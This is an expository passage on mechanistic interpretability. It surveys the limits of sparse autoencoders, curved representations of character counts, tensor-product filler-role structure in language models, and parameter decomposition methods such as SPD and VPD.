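These projects produced millions of latents with sensible labels. Whether the latents are the model's own parts is a separate question, and it depends partly on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, which they call slightly circular.

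The parts depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a single base64 latent in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. One of the three responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. All three are interpretable, and the researchers had not suspected the third distinction. But the method doesn't specify a dictionary size at which splitting should stop, so it cannot determine whether the model has one base64 feature or three.

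A second problem is that the penalty can be lower when the autoencoder describes two features with one latent. Suppose a model has one direction for words beginning with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both have strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Separate latents would give a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by building "begins with S" into the latent for "short". The general latent then does not activate on "short", though it still activates on "sun" and "salt".

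David Chanin and colleagues found cases of this kind and named the effect feature absorption. It is hard to notice with the usual checks. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked another model to judge whether the concept was present in texts that activated a latent. The general latent for S would pass this check, because every word that activates it begins with S. To find the missed words, a researcher has to test words beginning with S and see which ones don't activate it.

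In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents can be divided further. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split many latents into several parts. A latent for Einstein, for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added new information, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and others were variants of latents already there.

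A part can be real even if it has parts of its own. The microprocessor's adder consisted of one-bit adders, and both were real. The chip's design gave a reason to stop dividing at either level, because each had its own inputs, outputs and job. A dictionary gives no such reason, because the researcher chooses its size.

### Different seeds and random dictionaries

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which are set by a seed. If latents are the model's own parts, the seed should make little difference. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different seeds, and the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activations but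 should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Real language models have no ground truth to check a dictionary against, so for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, which nobody can know for a real model.

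When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no true directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the directions could be recovered, and the other designs had reconstructed the activations well using the wrong ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems likely in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%. Almost all the directions found were among the most common. The contents of a dictionary therefore depend on the text used to train it as well as on the language model.

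In another comparison, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because even a random transformer passes on information about which words it has received, and a latent that responds to a group of related words is easy to label. A clear label is therefore poor evidence of anything the model has learned.

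Korznikov and colleagues instead kept a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. They compared these versions with ordinary autoencoders on four common tests.

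| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions in predicting when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy in classifying texts with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Score for changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are close, but the soft-frozen dictionaries, which came nearest to the trained ones, were not very random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space usually have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, which is much higher. Completely frozen directions did noticeably worse at reconstruction (0.58) and at changing facts (about 0.6). They classified texts just as well, probably because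 the researchers could pick the best of 73,728 latents for each category and some would fit by chance.

Classification with a single latent therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the directions are right, while reconstruction and editing can at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a completely random one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists absorption, splitting and instability across seeds among the method's known problems.

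### The case for dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether features are fundamental or just a convenient description, but thought that one of their results favoured the first view. Dictionaries from different language models had mostly similar latents, and these latents resembled one another more than they resembled the units of their own model. This is consistent with the results from different seeds, because two dictionaries can share their clearest and most common latents and still differ in most of the rest.

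A second argument comes from the latents' effects on the output. The autoencoder was trained without regard to the output, so the base64 latent did not have to make the model write base64, but it does. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would accept this as evidence that the direction influences the output under the conditions tested. They deny that it shows that the latent is the only correct vehicle for base64, because many nearby directions, including those of the three smaller latents, might have a similar effect.

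Joshi and colleagues also suggest that training a dictionary on pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts could narrow the choice. Single texts don't show which features can change separately. With pairs, researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that the method recovers the concepts that vary. But if tone always changes along with topic in the data, no method can separate the two.

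Defenders can also point out that critics have mostly tested early designs and the usual scores, and that TopK's success with known directions shows how much design matters. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable on a real model, which suggests that real activations may not be sums of a fixed list of independent directions.

Perhaps the best argument for dictionaries is that they help researchers discover things they would otherwise have missed. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first used only probes and interventions to study how a language model breaks lines, and made little progress. They did not know which quantities to look for or where to look. A dictionary showed them both, and then led them to a structure that is not a list of separate directions.

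### Counting characters along a curve

Many texts, such as code and old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to determine whether the next word fits on the current line. In one of Gurnee's examples, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives text as tokens, which carry no information about their length in characters, so it has to learn the length of each token and keep a running count.

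Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually broke lines in the right places. In a dictionary of 10 million latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, they found ten latents that tracked the number of characters so far in the line. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents were active, one weakening as the next grew stronger.

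We would expect this pattern if the latents were approximating a curve. To check this, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 points lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions.

The model represents the count along a curve that bends back and forth through six dimensions. This keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates nearby counts, though the vectors for counts that are far apart can end up slightly similar, which causes some interference. If the model stored all 150 counts along one line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. A linear probe alone would have been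 misleading, because it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count and so could have suggested that the model stores the count as a position along one direction.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width of the line. To see how, suppose that the model stores a count i as the angle wi on a circle and a width k as the angle wk. An attention head that rotates the count by a fixed angle wδ and multiplies it by the width gets

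cos(w(i + δ − k)),

which is largest when k = i + δ. With δ = 3, it responds most strongly three characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. If i and k were single numbers, their product would just keep growing with the count and would not peak near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. A single head was not precise enough. One head, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but summing the outputs of several heads with different offsets separated the two cases. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

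Two interventions supported this account. Compared with removing six random dimensions, removing the six dimensions of the curve did substantial harm only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activations that encoded the count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also predicted a way to mislead the model. In one format for listing changes to code, a line's real text starts after the symbols "@@", and some of the counting heads had learned to attend to these symbols. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code.

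The ten latents and the curve are two representational decompositions of the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues consider both true, but say that the latents carry a "complexity tax". The latents divide one quantity into ten overlapping pieces, so explaining the computation with them requires describing how all ten interact with the latents for line width. With curves, the explanation is that a head turns one curve to line up with the other.

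Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, which they call "in some sense canonical", although a larger dictionary could have kept splitting it into ever shorter pieces. They did find another kind of splitting, in which three latents responded to counts from about 20 to 45, one in lines of any width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

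Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Alexander Modell and colleagues in which colours arranged by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century also formed curves, of much the same shape as the one for character counts. All of these are ordered quantities that researchers could name in advance. To draw the curve for character counts, Gurnee's group had to know that the count was the variable and then average the activations at each count. Researchers can't do that for a concept whose possible values are unknown, and no established method yet finds such shapes automatically.

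Automatic labels may not lead researchers to these latents either. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models and again found latents that each responded to a range of positions, but their automatic descriptions often failed to mention counting. When Gurnee and colleagues read the texts that activated their own latents, they found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these apart only after testing them on text in which they controlled the width of every line.

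## Sentences stored as combinations of words and roles

A dictionary of directions describes an activation vector as a sum of features, and a sum doesn't depend on order. If a network had one direction per word and added them up, "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat" would produce the same vector. To tell the sentences apart, the network has to link each animal to its role in the chase. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

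A network could use a separate direction for every pairing of a word with a role, such as cat-as-subject and cat-as-object. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, this would take 200,000 directions, and the two directions for "cat" would be unrelated. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) instead builds each pairing from a vector for the word and a vector for the role, which would take only 10,020 vectors.

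### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky's scheme applies to any structure made of items, called fillers, that occupy positions, called roles. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. A tensor product representation adds up the tables for all the pairs:

M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take "cat chases dog" and leave out the verb, which would need a third filler and role. Let

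cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1).

Then cat ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and dog ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum, M, has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

To find the subject, we multiply M by half the subject vector, (½, ½). The first row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the second gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cat. Multiplying M by half the object vector gives (0, 1), the vector for dog. The two words don't interfere because the role vectors are perpendicular. Words can be recovered exactly even if the role vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

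Suppose that four units hold the four numbers in M.

| Sentence | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat chases dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog chases cat | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat chases cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog chases dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Half the sum of the top two units is 1 if the subject is the cat and 0 if it is the dog. No single unit stores the subject, because the left-hand units have the same values for the first two sentences and the right-hand units have the same values for the last two, although the two sentences in each pair have different subjects.

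In this example "cat" still affects only the top row. If we change the word vectors to cat = (1, 1) and dog = (1, −1), both words affect all four units. "Cat chases dog" then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two units are zero only because the contributions of the two words cancel. This representation is fully distributed, but it can still be divided exactly into its parts.

### The argument over constituents

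Smolensky's work began as a response to an attack on connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. They called this systematicity, and explained it by supposing that both thoughts have the same constituents, parts that each represent something. They also required the physical counterparts of these constituents to cause the system's behaviour.

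Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A&B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A&B" contains "A", and the machine responds to that structure. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and changing it would not affect what the network does. Spreading the node over many units would not help, because the pieces of a pattern need not represent anything. They concluded that a network either lacks constituents, and so cannot explain systematicity, or merely implements a symbolic system in unusual hardware.

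Tensor products avoid this dilemma. A network can use simple operations to combine fillers with roles and extract them again, even though no word is stored in a separate place. Smolensky expected such a network to process a sentence by satisfying many weak constraints at once. Symbolic rules would describe the result only approximately, and he denied that the network would merely implement them.

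Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, reports one of their objections, which is that there is no unique way to split a vector into components. The matrix for "cat chases dog" shows the problem, because it also equals

(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1),

which could be two other words in two other roles. Nor is the vector for "cat" present in the matrix in the way that the word "cat" is present in the written sentence. A critic can therefore say that the constituents exist only in the analyst's description, and that a description cannot cause behaviour.

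Guarini, who defends Smolensky, accepts that the components are not literally present, and argues that this is why the network does not implement a classical system. He answers the objection that the division into components is not unique by noting that "Jack loves Jill" can also be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". We treat the words as the sentence's parts because a classical system is built to process them separately, and a network can also be built to separate particular fillers and roles.

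Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a network could just as easily be wired to represent "Jack loves Jill" without being able to represent "Jill loves Jack". Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general but not of those designed to use tensor products. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still rejected Smolensky's solution. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but defends their conclusion.

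Guarini's replies work for a network whose designer chose the fillers and roles. If nobody designed the network's code, someone has to show that the code contains fillers and roles and that they affect what the network does.

### Fitting words and roles to trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that had learned their own representations. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors. Their method, which *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) had introduced for recurrent networks, has three steps:

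1. **Propose.** The researchers choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each filler.
2. **Fit.** They train the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix W and a constant vector b so that W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b is as close as possible to the network's own vector for each input. The matrix is needed because a network may stretch or rotate the code.
3. **Substitute.** They replace the network's vector with the fitted one and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

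McCoy and colleagues first trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They trained ten networks for each pairing of one of the three tasks with one of four architectures, and fitted five role schemes to each network.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C |
|---|---|
| From the left | Second |
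| From the right | Third from last |
| Both directions | Second, and third from last |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z |
| No structure | Present |

With roles that counted from both ends, the networks averaged more than 99% accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. For a recurrent network that reversed lists, counting from the right worked nearly as well, while counting from the left worked poorly. The scheme without structure failed on all three tasks. But it succeeded for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

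These differences show that the method can fail, and that having more roles does not guarantee success. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles and always did worse than the two-way scheme, which has 21.

A good fit might still treat "C in third place" as a single item, unrelated to C anywhere else. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings during fitting. If a network stored the pairings as unrelated directions, the fit could place the withheld letters correctly only by chance, which is one time in six with three letters and three empty places. Most fits did much better than chance, which is good evidence that the networks reuse letter and position vectors. The exceptions were transformers that interleaved letters and, in a later experiment, a language model doing arithmetic.

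McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models. They used the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence because that is the first position where the model has processed all of the text. They trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the words from this vector. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the decoder made no mistakes with either the original vectors or the fitted ones.

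The result for more varied sentences is harder to interpret. In one model, GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder reconstructed 71% of them from the middle-layer vectors but 96% from the fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has an approximate, noisy version of the structure and that the fit cleans it up. But the fit starts from the correct words and roles, so it may also restore information that the model's vector has lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much information the model kept. Roles based on grammar did much worse on these sentences than roles based on word order, so the vector for the full stop seems to encode mainly the sequence of words.

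### Changing one component

To test whether a language model itself uses this structure, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input with fitted ones. With the best role scheme, the model's average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

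In the best scheme, the vector at each word or symbol encodes that item and all the earlier ones. Each item's role combines its place in the structure with the place where the model stores it. For example, the vector at an adjective describing the object also encodes the subject noun, in the role "subject noun, as stored at the object adjective". Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own item did worse.

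Replacing whole vectors does not test whether their components have separate effects, so McCoy and colleagues also edited individual components. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, for example, they calculated

new vector = old vector − (Z in third place) + (U in third place),

where each bracket stands for the fitted vector of that pairing. The edit may change every number in the vector, but if the account is right, it should change only one letter of the output. In the small networks, such edits almost always worked.

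In GPT-OSS they tried 31 kinds of edit, which produced the predicted output 90.3% of the time on average.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
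| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

After the adjective edit, GPT-OSS responded to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Changing only the edited item's vectors was usually enough to replace it with another item, but not to move it. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about sentence structure over many positions.

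These results weaken the objection that the constituents exist only in the analyst's description. The researchers specified a component in advance, changed it, and correctly predicted a new output. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still insist that a constituent must be literally present whenever the whole is, and editing a component cannot establish that. But their demand that constituents have causal effects matters more for explaining behaviour, and the components come close to meeting it.

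They do not meet it completely, since about one edit in ten failed. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully implementing them. It is not yet clear whether these departures are noise or help the network with the less regular parts of language. All six tasks are regular enough for a simple program to perform perfectly.

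The evidence also leaves part of the systematicity problem unsolved. Networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce the shared structure only for combinations that the network has encountered. Their test could not detect this because it withheld pairings from the fit but not from the network's training. Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that a network able to represent one arrangement cannot necessarily represent the other.

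McCoy and colleagues also describe only the representations. They do not try to explain which operations produce the vectors, or claim that the network ever computes a tensor product.

### A common explanation for several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that filler-role structure explains why several methods of studying networks work. The simplest case is analogy by subtraction. Writing ⟨2 1 7⟩ for a network's vector for that sequence, the structure implies

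⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂),

where f₅ and f₁ are the fillers for 5 and 1, and r₂ is the second position. The digits on either side cancel out, so changing 1 to 5 in second place shifts the vector by the same amount in any sequence.

Other methods can be described in the same terms. A linear probe for the subject reads out the subject, as multiplying by half the subject vector does in the cat example. A latent in a sparse autoencoder can represent one word in one role. Activation patching replaces one filler with another by copying an activation from one input into the network's processing of a different input.

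Zhang and McCoy tested this by building probes, autoencoders and a version of patching directly from a fitted tensor product. On sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The autoencoders reconstructed 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders did. In three language models, their version of patching had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999.

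This shows that filler-role structure is enough to explain the methods' success, but not that it is necessary. If a network had an unrelated direction for every pairing of word and role and added up the directions for the pairings in a sentence, changing one word would still shift the vector by a constant amount, and probes, autoencoders and patching could all still work. The patching experiment could hardly have distinguished between the two accounts. It used 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, but the sentences had only 82 content words and three roles, so the fit had enough freedom to give every pairing its own direction.

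Other results suggest that the parts are shared. Zhang and McCoy report that their fits also worked for pairings withheld during fitting, and that probes for different positions could use the same filler vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), a separate group, provide related evidence in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, using probes that read filler-role information from transformers. McCoy and colleagues caution that a probe may pick up only a small part of what a vector contains, whereas their method tries to reconstruct the whole vector.

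Zhang and McCoy offer their proposal as a richer alternative to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues consider that hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. The new proposal may have similar limits, since Zhang and McCoy tested it only on six-item sequences and sentences with one fixed pattern. In the language models, the fits explained as little as about 60% of the variance.

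### How much depends on the choice of roles

The data can rule out a bad role scheme. For example, counting from the left failed for a network that reversed lists. The data are less useful for choosing between schemes that work. Roles that count from both ends include all the information in roles that count from one end, so they can fit any network that the simpler roles fit, even if the network itself doesn't keep track of both positions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they would have to remove parts of a successful scheme until nothing more could be removed without making the scheme fail. They did not try, because they wanted to know whether networks use any filler-role structure, not which one.

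If every sentence has the same form as "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so researchers cannot tell a scheme based on grammatical roles from one based on numbered positions. In the GPT-OSS experiments, the researchers wrote rules that assigned each item a role suited to the task, such as the second letter in the list assigned to the variable x. They had to understand the task already to write these rules. In five of the six tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles, although McCoy and colleagues present evidence that this was not why it was best.

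An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, and McCoy and colleagues think something similar will be necessary for more varied text. They chose the roles themselves to separate the question of how a network represents information from what it represents. Learned roles would remove some of the researcher's influence, but someone would still have to work out what each role meant.

A better way to compare two schemes is to test an edit for which they predict different results. McCoy and colleagues did this for two of the sentence tasks, comparing edits based on grammatical structure with edits based only on word order. The grammatical edits usually worked, while the word-order edits usually failed. So for these tasks GPT-OSS relies on something closer to grammar than to numbered positions, even though numbered positions had fit reasonably well.

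## A language model divided by what its weights do

Fillers and roles describe what a language model's vectors contain, but not the operations that turn one vector into the next. Some researchers study these operations by training simpler parts to imitate a whole layer, while others split the weights into pieces.

### Imitating a layer with simpler parts

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder has almost the same structure, but it predicts a multi-layer perceptron's output vector from its input vector. Each latent detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output, so it describes a small operation as well as an item of information. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also add to the outputs of later layers.

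Once transcoders have replaced a model's perceptrons, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a particular text, with the active latents as its nodes. The strength of an arrow is one latent's contribution to another, calculated as activation times sensitivity, which is roughly how Melander and colleagues calculated a unit's contribution to the output. Researchers can then explain the prediction step by step by following the strongest arrows back from the predicted word.

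This account is accurate only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the original layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder's layer is much wider than the one it replaces and often uses different non-linear functions, so the transcoder can match the original layer's outputs using computations that layer could not perform.

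Suppose a network stores the hour as a point on a circle, and a layer adds three hours by rotating every point through 90°. A transcoder could imitate this with twelve latents, each of which detects one hour and writes the hour three later. Every latent would have a sensible label, even though the network performs a single rotation. The latents would not show which weights to change to make the network add four hours instead. They might also fail at times between the hours, such as half past five, where the rotation would still work.

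An arrow's strength also holds only for small changes on one text. If an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one position, a small change in the scores has hardly any effect, so the arrow is weak even if removing its source would change the output a lot.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem of imitation by using only the network's own weights. It treats them as one long vector θ and writes that vector as a sum of components:

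θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Each component has a number for every weight, so it can span units, attention heads and layers. Any combination of components is a possible setting of the original network's weights, unlike a combination of a transcoder's latents.

The method assumes that a network uses only some of its components on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that uses weights scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. If one component stores this fact, removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

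There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the components have to meet three requirements. They must add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should be as simple as possible. The last requirement rules out the trivial answer of treating the whole network as a single component.

In the network that stored five features in two dimensions, the first weight matrix has two rows and five columns. These requirements favour dividing it into five pieces, each containing one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is active, the other four pieces contribute nothing, so the network needs just one. Two pieces would be enough to make up the matrix, but most inputs would need both.

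The second matrix also divides into five pieces, one for each output. When feature 1 is active, the piece for output 2 produces 0.309, which the constant −0.309 cancels. The output is zero with or without that piece. The number of useful pieces in a matrix can therefore exceed its rank. Any method has to allow for this if networks compute with features in superposition.

This division follows what the network does, including its mistakes. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network wrongly outputs feature 2. Reproducing that output requires pieces 1 and 3 of the first matrix but only piece 2 of the second.

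Braun's group published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the k components with the largest estimated effects and trains them to reproduce the original output. The method found the known parts of this kind of toy network and of two other toy networks, one that computed more functions than it had units and one that spread each function over several layers.

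The method needed too much memory for much larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 67 million weights would need 670 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network, and gradients often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

### Rank-one pieces and causal importance

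Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. They divided each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Given an input x, subcomponent c produces u꜀(v꜀ · x). It measures how much of the direction v꜀ is in x and outputs that amount of the direction u꜀. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, while each of its subcomponents needs only 1,536. A more complicated operation, such as a rotation, takes several subcomponents, which researchers have to group together afterwards.

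The new method also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct question about removal. A subcomponent's causal importance, g, is a number between 0 and 1 for each input. If g = 0, multiplying the subcomponent by any number from 0 to 1 should leave the output unchanged. If g = 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** A separate predictor estimates g for every subcomponent from the original network's activations.
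2. **Weaken.** The method multiplies each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. **Compare.** It runs the network with these altered weights and measures how far the output has moved from the original.
4. **Adjust.** It changes the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce this difference, with a penalty on high values of g and another on any gap between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

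The penalty lowers each g until weakening the subcomponent further would damage the output too much. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey report that the method recovered the known parts of all the earlier toy networks. It also succeeded on two harder networks where the attribution-based method had failed.

### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

A simpler test would be to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same, but pieces that have nothing to do with how the network works can pass it.

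A layer that copies two numbers has the 2 × 2 identity matrix as its weight matrix. The natural division has a piece A that copies the first number and a piece B that copies the second. The input (1, 1) needs both. Suppose we add a piece D whose four entries are all ½. D alone turns (1, 1) into (1, 1), so it seems to replace both A and B for this input. With D added, the pieces no longer sum to the identity matrix, so we also add a remainder R = −D. The four pieces then sum to the identity matrix again, and we can claim that (1, 1) needs only D.

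| Pieces switched on | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| D alone | (1, 1) |
| A, B, D and R | (1, 1) |
| A, B and D | (2, 2) |
| D and R | (0, 0) |

The output is correct if we remove all three supposedly unneeded pieces (A, B and R) or none of them, but it doubles if we remove only R. The output therefore also depends on whether the other pieces cancel, so the claim that only D matters is false. The natural division passes the same test. On (1, 1) it has no unneeded pieces to remove. On (1, 0) it needs only A, and removing B doesn't change the output because B produces nothing.

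Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case. One could make a separate component for every text in the training data, each reproducing the network's output on that text alone, and add a remainder to correct the sum. The network would appear to need only one component per text, but the components would amount to a table of answers. Switching on the components for other texts would reveal the problem.

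The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should explain the model's output on both texts.

Randomly switching unneeded pieces back on also limits what the predictor of causal importance can do. For the language model that Bushnaq's group later decomposed, the predictor was an eight-layer transformer with roughly 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which is about eight times as many as the language model had. It could also use text after the current position, which the language model could not. If its predictions directly decided which pieces were on, the predictor could do part of the computation through its choice of pieces. The random switching makes this much harder.

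### From toy networks to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the stochastic method to text. They started with a two-layer transformer that received random tokens, with a special marker at the end and at one earlier position. The network had to output the token that followed the earlier marker. It did this in two steps. At the position after the earlier marker, it stored which token came before. At the final marker, it then searched for that stored information.

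The decomposition recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent for each of the matrices that determined where attention went, and 11 for the matrix that carried the answer to the end, presumably because that matrix had to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

They then decomposed GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Two of the 96 subcomponents in use, both in the first perceptron, responded only to parts of Bryant's name. Suppressing their directions made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on "golf". However, a decomposition based on two sentences cannot show what else a subcomponent does. Christensen and Smith also tested the suppression on 100 artificial facts, but acknowledge that their evaluation was narrow.

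### Searching for the worst combination

Random removal can miss serious faults because errors tend to cancel. Suppose that 100 pieces judged unneeded each affect an output, half of them adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. With all of them on, the total is zero. If we weaken each by a random amount, the typical error is only about 0.03, but if we remove just the pieces that subtract, the error is 0.5.

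Bushnaq and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, in an April 2026 paper. VPD keeps the random test but adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the unneeded pieces, and trains the decomposition to withstand that weakening. In decompositions trained without the optimiser, they found combinations of weakened pieces that made a language model's predictions worse than random guesses.

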